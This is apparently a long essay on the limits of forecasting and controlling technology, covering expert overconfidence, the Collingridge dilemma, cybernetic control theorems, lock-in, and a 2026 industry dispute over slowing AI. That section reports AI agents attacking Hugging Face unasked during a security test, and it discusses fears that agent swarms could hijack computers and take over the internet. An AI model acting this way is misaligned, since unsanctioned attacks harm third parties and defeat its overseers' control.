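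How people chose these stories is a bigger problem than their details. If experts had made a thousand confident denials about technology and 99% were right, ten would still be wrong, which is more than enough for a list of famous mistakes. Someone looking for such examples would find them whether experts were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so finding them is almost no evidence about how often experts are wrong. Estimating that would require checking a random sample of denials from old books and journals.

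A defender can reply that the list of very important technologies is short. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important inventions, and both surprised nearly all the experts, then at least 2% of those inventions were surprises. That is a sensible minimum if both stories are accurate. It refutes the claim that leading scientists would surely see a major invention coming, but it can't show that their denials are usually wrong.

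### Confident promises

Clarke's examples are all of experts who expected too little. He summed them up in his law that an elderly and distinguished scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, but very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Anyone who uses this law to predict dates will make the opposite mistake and expect too much too soon. Clarke's own chart of the future predicted landings on other planets around 1980 and colonies there around 2000. Herbert Simon, who had worked out how a published election forecast could remain accurate, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

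Tetlock found that experts erred in both directions. Of the events they considered sure things, 27% failed to happen, while 15% of those they considered nearly impossible did happen. Kahn and Wiener likewise promised too much in their list of a hundred innovations. People remember mistaken claims of impossibility more easily because the aeroplane or reactor is there to remind them, while a failed promise usually leaves no reminder.

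People who promise that a technology will succeed can be as closed-minded as people who deny that it can. A promoter of a new kind of reactor who dismisses every question about cost as a lack of vision isn't engaging with a relevant alternative, that the reactor will work but nobody will buy it. Being willing to believe in remarkable machines therefore doesn't make someone open-minded, though admirers of bold forecasts often assume it does.

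### Incentives and ignorance

Forecasters have reasons to sound certain that are unrelated to the evidence. Suppose a commentator privately gives a dramatic event a 30% chance. If she says it will happen and it does, she becomes famous and gains 10 points of reputation. If it doesn't, few people remember, and she loses 1 point. Her expected gain is $0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 1 = 2.3$, while saying "30%" gains her nothing. Once her reputation rests on the prediction, she also has a reason not to withdraw it.

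Customers encourage this by rarely checking whether forecasts are accurate. Gardner and Tetlock write that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and almost nothing on testing them. They recount how the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young statistician in the Second World War, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

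Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because Tetlock's experts were overconfident even though they were anonymous and had no audience to impress. Experts may carry habits formed in public into their private judgement, but people in ordinary quiz experiments are overconfident too, and they have no forecasting careers to protect.

People in closed ignorance don't recognise that some outcomes are unknown to them. The National Research Council traces this to false knowledge and to reluctance to think about disruption that would threaten their goals. It cites the marketing researcher Gerard Tellis, who argues that new products ruin established companies less because of the technology than because the companies fail to imagine a mass market and are unwilling to move resources into it. Such a company may have excellent engineers who know all about the new product.

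Closed ignorance and closed-mindedness overlap without being the same. Someone who knows about a possibility and refuses to consider it is closed-minded, but that possibility is not unknown to them. Someone in open ignorance admits that there may be outcomes they have not thought of, and may still be surprised. The Council distinguishes four sources of such surprise:

- One person lacks information that others have.
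- A whole group shares similar views, or nobody in it has done the necessary research.
- A shock comes from outside, or people's preferences, technologies or institutions change.
- People have the data but lack the tools to understand how the parts of a complex system affect one another.

Willingness to listen helps most with the first two, and much less with an unexpected shock or a system that nobody can model. A surprised forecaster has therefore not necessarily been closed-minded.

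The Council also warns forecasters against assuming that future users will share their tastes. Its examples in 2010 included preferences for paper books and meeting in person. This is a common way to be closed-minded without holding any explicit belief, because people may never notice the assumption.

### Ignoring alternatives and persisting against the evidence

Nobody has time to consider every alternative. Battaly requires engagement only with relevant options, but people can disagree about relevance, and a closed-minded person will tend to dismiss options they dislike as irrelevant. One way to decide whether to consider an option is to compare the cost of investigating it with the expected benefit. Suppose a city is about to spend heavily on a power station, and there is a 1% chance that a new technology will make it obsolete within ten years. If knowing this would save the city £50 million,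 and a £20,000 review would have an even chance of detecting it, the expected benefit is £250,000, so the review is well worth the money. If the probability is one in 100,000, the expected benefit is £250, and the city can reasonably ignore the idea.

This calculation depends on an estimate from the people whose openness is in doubt. Someone sure that the technology is nonsense will put in one in 100,000. They could check that figure against their own record by counting how many of the things they once called nearly impossible have since happened. Tetlock's 15% is a useful warning, but it comes from political outcomes he had chosen as worth asking about, and it would make no sense to apply it to perpetual-motion machines.

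Some philosophers go further and say that closed-mindedness can be a virtue. Battaly argues in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* that it can be one in an epistemically hostile environment, which is one full of falsehoods and bad sources. *Being openminded about openmindedness* lists wartime propaganda and racists' arguments among the cases in which other writers have defended it. An investor who receives a hundred press releases a week about revolutionary batteries has a similar problem, and may do best to ignore them all and wait for independent tests. She will occasionally hear about a real advance late, but she is closed to only one kind of source and remains open to better evidence.

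Carter and Gordon, in *Openmindedness and Truth*, argue that open-mindedness has no essential connection to truth. Someone who already has the right answer can only lose accuracy by being talked out of it. This is a fair objection to valuing openness for its own sake, but it is weaker when applied to long-range forecasting. Someone forecasting the energy supply of 2055 cannot know today that the forecast is right, and will receive thirty years of new evidence before then.

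Historians and philosophers of science have also defended stubbornness. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists make progress because most of them accept a shared framework and work out its details instead of constantly questioning it. If they gave up a theory at the first failed prediction, they would never find out what it could do. Imre Lakatos agreed that scientists may protect the core of a theory by adjusting other assumptions, as long as the adjustments lead to new predictions and at least some of these turn out to be right. He called a research programme degenerating when scientists only patched the theory after each failure.

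The career of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier shows why the condition matters. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades and never found one, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier had good reason to try the same idea again, and only the failed searches could show that this time the theory was at fault. By Lakatos's standard, Samuelson's postponed dates look degenerating, since each revision only accommodated the failure of the previous forecast.

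Kuhn and Lakatos were also writing about which theories scientists should work on, whereas a forecaster has to say how likely something is. An inventor can sensibly spend twenty years on a machine she gives a 10% chance of working, if success would be valuable enough. Her persistence helps others find out whether it can work, and she doesn't need to tell investors that the chance is 90%. If Wilbur Wright's story is accurate, he kept building gliders even though he believed in 1901 that flight was fifty years away.

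## The claim to control where technology goes

Anyone who claims to control where a technology will go over the long term is claiming a power that even its inventors seldom have. Wilbur and Orville Wright controlled the design of their own flying machine and influenced a century of aviation, but they had little say in what other people did with the invention. Orville wrote in 1917 that the brothers had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible. By then, both sides in the First World War were dropping bombs from aircraft.

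### Prediction, control and influence

Astronomers can predict the solar eclipses of 2100 to within a few minutes, but they can't change their timing. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps a room near 20 °C without forecasting the weather, by switching the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. This works because the heating acts within minutes and the thermostat measures the result straight away, so errors stay small. Someone trying to steer an industry may have to wait ten years to see what a policy has done.

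Influence is weaker than control. Suppose a government wants most new lorries in 2050 to run on hydrogen, and the chance of this is 5% if it does nothing and 15% if it pays the largest subsidy it can afford. The government has influence, since it can triple the chance, but it will probably fail. It would have control only if it could choose hydrogen, batteries or diesel and make whichever it chose very likely, say 95%.

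Governments can sometimes control where a project goes. In 1961 the United States set out to land a man on the Moon before 1970, and in 1969 it did. The government had chosen a single goal less than nine years away, put one agency in charge, and at the peak gave that agency more than 4% of the federal budget. NASA did not have the same control over what came next. It proposed a space station and flights to Mars for the following decades, but the government declined to pay for most of the plan.

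### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, gave the best-known argument that control tends to come at the wrong time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that while a technology is young, nobody can foresee its harmful effects with enough confidence to justify restricting it. By the time the harm is plain, people have built industries, towns and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. The conclusion that control always comes too early or too late also assumes that there is no period in between when people know enough to act and the technology is still easy to change.

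One of his examples is the motor car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance, and road builders dealt with it. The commissioners could hardly have foreseen traffic jams, exhaust fumes and suburbs that people could reach only by car. By the time these problems were obvious, millions of people depended on cars to get to work.

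The dilemma is a common danger, but it isn't inevitable. Whether people can still change a technology once they understand its harms depends on how quickly they learn and how quickly the cost of change rises. Suppose a product costs £10 million to redesign at launch, the cost doubles every five years as more people come to rely on it, and a redesign would prevent £200 million of harm whenever it happened. The redesign would be worthwhile for nearly 22 years. If the harm comes to light after fifteen years, the redesign costs £80 million, still much less than the harm it would prevent. After thirty years it costs £640 million, and people will probably put up with the harm.

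Leaded petrol is a difficult case for both of Collingridge's premises. In 1925, soon after it went on sale, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison people in cities. Companies sold it anyway, so the main problem was a lack of power to stop them. Governments later removed it even though drivers, refiners and carmakers all depended on it, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. A defender of Collingridge can reply that Henderson's warning was one of many about new products in the 1920s, and that nobody could yet prove it right. The removal also took about fifty years, which is roughly what Collingridge would have expected.

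Another objection is that the dilemma treats society as one person who learns and then acts. In practice, the people who learn about a harm early often cannot prevent it, and those who could may profit from the delay. Better forecasts would not solve that problem. Collingridge had little hope of better forecasts, and recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply after problems appear.

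### What a controller needs

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication, worked out a limit on what any controller can do. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he used the word variety for the number of different states that something can be in. Twelve different faults might occur in a chemical plant whose operators have only three possible responses. Assume that under any one response, different faults lead to different results. With twelve faults and three responses, the operators must use at least one response for four or more faults, and these lead to at least four different results. However clever they are, they can't hold the plant to fewer than four. In general,

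$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

where $V_D$ is the variety of disturbances, $V_R$ that of the controller's responses and $V_O$ that of the outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety. Ashby summed it up by saying that only variety can destroy variety.

The law of requisite variety limits people who want a precise outcome much more than people who want to avoid a particular harm. A ministry that has only a tax, a subsidy and a ban seems badly equipped to steer a technology that thousands of companies can develop in different directions. But if it wants only to keep a poisonous chemical out of rivers, one well-enforced ban can deal with a hundred uses of that chemical, because the law's assumption that different disturbances lead to different results no longer holds.

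In 1970 Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. People often quote the title as proof that nobody can control what they can't model, which would make long-range control depend on long-range knowledge. In the theorem, a system takes a state $s$ with a known probability, a regulator makes a response $r$, and the two together determine a result $z$. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it makes the results as uniform as possible, measured by their entropy:

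$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the result is always the same. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way, so that $r = h(s)$ for some function $h$. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different results, it could lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever result was more common. So in a best regulator, all the responses to a given state must lead to the same result, and the regulator can drop all but one of them.

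The "model" in the title is the function $h$. A lock keeper follows such a function if he opens the gates to one setting when the river is low and another when it is high. He also follows one if he leaves the gates half open all year and never looks at the river, and if that happens to keep the water level steady, he still counts as a model of the river. The theorem doesn't require him to forecast anything, because he responds to the river's present state. Uniform results can also be bad, since the outcomes have zero entropy even if the keeper floods the town every day.

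John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, proposed a stronger version in 2021. His regulator has limited memory and must store its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. To do as well as possible on all of them, it has to keep the information needed to work out how likely each state of the system is. That information is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, but the result depends on the extra assumptions. Neither theorem shows that a controller must be able to foresee the distant future.

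### How long influence lasts

Wars, new governments and rival inventions can all cancel what someone has done to steer a technology. If such events arrive at random at an average rate of $r$ a year, the chance that none has come after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-rt}$$

If efforts to steer technology lose their influence at a continuous rate of 2% a year, each has a 37% chance of lasting 50 years, and half would be gone after about 35 years. At 10% a year, the chance of lasting 50 years falls to 0.7%, and half would be gone after about 7 years.

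Nobody knows $r$ for a new technology, and this uncertainty makes lasting influence more likely than the average rate implies. If annual rates of 2% and 10% are equally plausible, the chance that influence lasts 50 years is the average of 37% and 0.7%, or about 19%. Using the average rate of 6% would give 5%.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney used a model of this kind in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermists believe that in many decisions the effects on the far future matter most, and their critics reply that nobody can predict those effects. Tarsney considered efforts to prevent human extinction, whose benefits might be cancelled by later events, such as a second catastrophe that kills everyone anyway. He found that such efforts can still have a very high expected value, because $r$ might be tiny and the future population huge. But this result may depend on small probabilities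 of enormous gains, and he left open whether people should act on those.

Extinction is the clearest example of lock-in, an outcome that later events can't undo. Weaker forms are common in technology. The order of letters on English keyboards dates from typewriters of the 1870s and has outlasted the machines it was meant for. The economist Brian Arthur explained such cases by increasing returns, in which each new user makes a product more attractive to the next. In a model of the kind he used, an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, standing for two rival standards. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles, and it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

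Adding one extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. Adding it when the urn already holds fifty of each colour raises that share to only 50.5%. An early push can therefore have a large and permanent effect, but it doesn't control the outcome, because even with the extra red ball at the start, red ends up in the minority one time in four.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI that can do everything people can would allow much longer lock-in. An institution could store its goals digitally, copy them without error and have AI systems enforce them as long as it faced no stronger opponent. That would bring $r$ close to zero, but only for someone who already had that much power, and what they locked in could still be a mistake.

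### Claims of inevitability

People who call a technology inevitable are making an especially strong claim to know the future, even though they seem to be giving up any claim to control it. They have to believe that the outcome is close to certain whatever anybody does, including under policies nobody has tried.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish strong and weak forms of the belief that AI will transform human life. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge held the strong form. In 1983 he wrote that people could be more certain of the transformation than of the technical process that would cause it. He said that nobody could yet predict this process and that it was not important. The philosopher Nick Bostrom held the weak form, that a transformation is likely if current trends continue and if machines far more intelligent than people are feasible.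 Bostrom's version is easier to criticise because critics can examine whether its conditions hold.

Fisher and Severini also recall a similar, older prediction by the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s, Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to technology and thought in general, and expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In his data, world coal output had doubled about every ten years, but since 1900 it has doubled only three or four times.

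Believers in inevitability have better arguments than extrapolation. Vinge later added that people have so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they will stop at nothing to build them first, and the history of simultaneous invention suggests that one inventor's refusal rarely matters much. But people have not done some things that seem feasible. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced the birth of cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a human being. Thirty years of restraint doesn't prove that no one ever will, but people can't plan around a prediction that someone eventually will, because it doesn't include a date.

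Fisher and Severini add that believing a technology is inevitable pushes companies and countries to race, which can help bring it about, as other published forecasts can help bring about what they predict.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a claim of this kind in an essay in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In the same essay he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable, though he thought a slight moderation possible. In September he called on the whole industry to slow down. The events of the summer may have made slowing possible, in which case his January judgement had not allowed for such events. If they did not, either he was wrong in January or the September plan will fail.

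### Ozone and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful attempt to change the course of an established technology worldwide. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The chemists were right, but no model had predicted the deep seasonal hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. In the protocol, governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries moved their deadline to 1996.

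The treaty made these changes easy. It requires a scientific review at least every four years, and its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. They have cut production of those chemicals by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

The Montreal Protocol comes close to controlling CFCs, but its negotiators in 1987 did not foresee what would follow. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those too. In 2018 scientists found that someone was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. CFCs were also unusually easy to control because a few large companies made most of them and could develop substitutes.

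Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had a more doubtful effect. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the treaty. Kennedy's figure was a warning, not a careful estimate of what would happen without a treaty. Many countries never wanted the bomb, and the United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on American protection to stop them from building one, which it could have done without the treaty.

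India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret nuclear programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then agreed on stricter inspections. A government that fears invasion may see no substitute for the bomb, whereas refrigerator makers could switch to another gas. Governments have probably influenced the spread of nuclear weapons considerably, but nobody can say how much, and they have not controlled it.

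### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

In 2026 the leading AI developers began to argue in public about whether anyone could or should slow them down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or pause development, while OpenAI said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, although nobody had asked them to. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

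In September, Amodei (2026) responded with a forecast and a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI behave as intended. His forecast has a date but will be hard to score, because a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet by September 2027 without having done so.

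His argument about timing fits Collingridge's dilemma closely. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas now researchers could learn a great deal. But he had also complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He was in effect claiming that there is a short period after people can understand the dangers of AI and before it becomes entrenched.

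Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the Anthropic CEO's call to slow down, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, but they did not all mean the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to prevent accidents like the one in July, which happened during testing.

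Smaller companies objected that a slowdown would protect the leaders. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute whose model was about six months behind the best. He expected whoever had the strongest model to dominate the market after a freeze. Four customers sued the leading companies, alleging an illegal agreement to slow progress. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and other opponents said it would let Chinese companies get ahead. China's state-run press was also hostile, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

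Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November, and the passage disclosing it appears in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

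These figures limit what a delay can achieve. If the leader postpones a dangerous ability by $d$ months and the nearest rival, $g$ months behind, carries on as before, the world gains only

$$\min(d, g)$$

months. With a rival two months behind, a six-week delay gains six weeks, but a delay of a year gains only two months. If every American company slowed down together and Chinese companies did not, the gain would be at most six to twelve months, which is less than the year or two Amodei hoped for or only just enough. The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same. It could widen if China had fewer advanced chips or if Chinese companies had been copying American models, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants restrictions on both. So his goal depends on foreign companies and governments that he can't control.

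It is also unclear whether the pauses slowed progress. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". By late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists new products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early October. Companies can release finished models while they delay the next ones, so these launches are consistent with real pauses but aren't evidence that progress slowed.

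A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original training date or can check the new one. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October document for investors, before its shares began trading. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they saw the company's plans in advance. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised.

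OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a method of control that relies less on forecasting. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare models by how well they predict text. The usual measure is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^L$, and lower values of both are better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 37% and 40%. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw striking new abilities in mathematics and computer security. Pachocki said that it had not been obvious beforehand which abilities would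 appear at which level, and that OpenAI did not know what would come between 0.70 and 0.68.

He therefore wanted companies to agree on a level that none would pass until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Like a thermostat, this ties action to a measurement instead of a forecast, but perplexity measures danger only indirectly, while a thermostat measures the temperature it controls. A company that stopped at 0.70 might still get dangerous abilities out of the same model through later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or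 who would verify it.

At the end of November both companies described their aims in terms of control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. This is a statement about what should happen, and making it doesn't require knowing the future. Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed risk, like a throw of dice, and wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. He proposed laws requiring audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress, but considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

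Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country took part. The answer would separate Amodei's doubts about feasibility from his view that AI is worth building. Amodei is surely right that careless developers can increase the risk, but it doesn't follow that careful ones can make it very small. That would require somebody to know which choices are right and enough of the other developers to make them too.

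### Steering by correction

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could set technology on a safe course in advance. His essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, quoted in Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), argued that most first guesses about technological changes are wrong and that looking for "automatically safe channels" must lead to frustration. He saw "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" as the remaining option. Collingridge similarly advised choosing technologies that people can correct, and planners have since developed methods for doing this.

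RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could fail within the plan's lifetime. For each, they choose signposts, observable signs that the assumption is failing. They also look for actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, and for hedges that would limit the damage if it doesn't.

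Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND described robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test several plans by computer in thousands of possible futures and calculate each plan's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan for that future. They look for a plan with low regret across many futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, revise it for those conditions, and test it again. People who disagree about how likely the futures are can still agree on such a plan.

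Adaptive pathways are sequences of decisions that depend on what happens. London's flood protection plan to 2100 is an example. Engineers monitor the sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or postpone major work, such as replacing the Thames Barrier, depending on how fast the water rises. The only decisions they have to make early are about things they can't do later, such as keeping land free for new defences.

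A hypothetical example shows when such flexibility is worth its cost. A port's managers expect most ships in 2050 to run on ammonia. They can build a large ammonia terminal now, or reserve land and build in stages for whichever fuels become common. The table gives the port's profit in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Mostly ammonia (the forecast) | Several fuels | Ammonia banned as too toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
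| Ammonia terminal | 100 | 20 | −50 |
| Building in stages | 70 | 60 | 30 |

Say that the port considers a mixture of fuels three times as likely as a ban. If the forecast is wrong, the terminal then earns $0.75 \times 20 - 0.25 \times 50 = 2.5$ on average, and building in stages earns $0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 30 = 52.5$. If the forecast has probability $p$, the terminal is the better choice on average only when

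$$100p + 2.5(1-p) > 70p + 52.5(1-p)$$

This simplifies to $30p > 50(1-p)$, or $p > 62.5\%$. The exact odds of a ban matter little, since the threshold would rise only to 67% if a ban were as likely as a mixture of fuels.

A manager who is 90% sure of the forecast will therefore build the terminal, and the port will gain if such confident forecasts come true 90% of the time. If they come true only 45% of the time, as Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations did, the terminal earns £46 million on average, while building in stages earns £60 million. The port only needs to know how much to trust the forecaster, not which forecast is right. A manager who can't put a figure on that trust can compare the plans' largest regrets instead. The terminal's is £80 million, if ammonia is banned, and the staged plan's is £30 million, if the forecast comes true.

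That £30 million is the price of flexibility, and sometimes it is too high. A half-built tunnel is useless, and NASA could not have reached the Moon on time by waiting to see which rocket became popular. Suppliers may also refuse to invest in a technology if its buyers won't commit to it. And a flexible plan helps only if somebody watches the signposts, admits that the assumption has failed and has the authority to change course. The Montreal Protocol's members had years to do this after each surprise, but in a hard transition time may run out before anyone understands the measurements.

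## Models built before an abrupt transition

People interpret measurements using a model, which is a set of variables and the relations between them. They may write the model as equations or keep it in their heads. Before an abrupt transition, everyone's model is based on the old conditions, so forecasters need to know which parts of it are likely to fail.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose an analyst forecasts sales of electric cars from their price. In her data, every 10% cut in price raised sales by 15%, so she expects a large rise when batteries get cheaper. The simplest possible error is a wrong number, such as 15% when the true effect is 12%. More data of the same kind will correct that.

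She may also have left out a variable, such as the number of public chargers. While chargers were plentiful, their number made no difference to sales, and her model fitted well without it. Once drivers have to queue, cutting prices adds few sales. This is a structural error, meaning that the model has the wrong variables or the wrong relations between them. Another ten years of data from before the queues would not have revealed it, because chargers never ran short in those years.

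A model with all the right variables can still fail if people respond to the change. Makers of petrol cars who see their customers leaving may cut their own prices, and then the old relation between the price of electric cars and their sales stops holding. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. One of his cases was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

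$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect when they agree on wages. If people have always expected 2%, an economist who has never heard of $\pi^e$ will find that $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ fits the data perfectly. She will advise the government that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%. It will, for a while. Then people come to expect 6%, and unemployment goes back to 5% with inflation three times as high. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9% and unemployment of 8.5%, a combination that the old relation ruled out, although a jump in oil prices was partly to blame.

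Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Critics replied that most policies are small variations on earlier ones, so the old relations usually hold well enough. That is a good defence of ordinary economic forecasting, but it gives little support to models built before an abrupt transition, because such a transition is not a small variation on what came before. Lucas's remedy doesn't help technology forecasters much either, since they expect technology itself to change.

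### Small errors in nonlinear models

People often hope that a nearly correct model will give nearly correct forecasts. The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and two colleagues attacked this hope in 2014 with an example about fish in a pond. Let $x$ be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let $y = x(1-x)$. The forecaster's model and the true rule for the next season's fish are

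$$x_{\text{model}} = 4y \qquad\qquad x_{\text{true}} = 3.92y + 0.32y^2$$

Over one season the two never differ by more than 0.005. Starting both from exactly the same number of fish gives these results:

| Season | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.300 | 0.840 | 0.022 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.043 | 0.166 |
| Pond | 0.300 | 0.837 | 0.025 | 0.346 | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.905 |

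By the tenth season the forecaster expects an almost empty pond when it is a third full. The forecaster counted the fish perfectly, so the error comes from the model itself, not from inexact measurements like those that spoil weather forecasts. Careful forecasters run a model from many slightly different starting points and turn the results into probabilities. Frigg and colleagues showed that an error in the model's structure can make those probabilities badly wrong too, so someone who bet at the model's odds would tend to go broke.

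The philosopher Eric Winsberg and his colleagues objected that one striking example proves little. No theorem shows that most small structural errors grow like this, and the fish equation belongs to a family that mathematicians study because it is erratic. They also pointed out that climate scientists, the main target, try to predict averages over decades, which can be much steadier than any single path. These objections are fair. Whether a small structural error matters depends on the quantity being forecast, and forecasters can only find out by changing the model's structure a little and seeing whether the forecast changes.

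### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Most technology trends are smoother than the fish pond, but they pose a different problem because several structures can fit the same past. Suppose one forecaster expects a quantity to double every year forever, and another expects it to grow in the same way at first but level off at 1,000 times its starting value. After three years, the first predicts 8 times the starting value and the second predicts 7.94, a difference too small for ordinary measurements to detect. The predictions are 1,024 and 506 after ten years, and 32,768 and 970 after fifteen. If both structures made the observed data about equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them almost unchanged, so a close fit to the past can rule out structures that fit badly but can't help forecasters choose among those that fit well.

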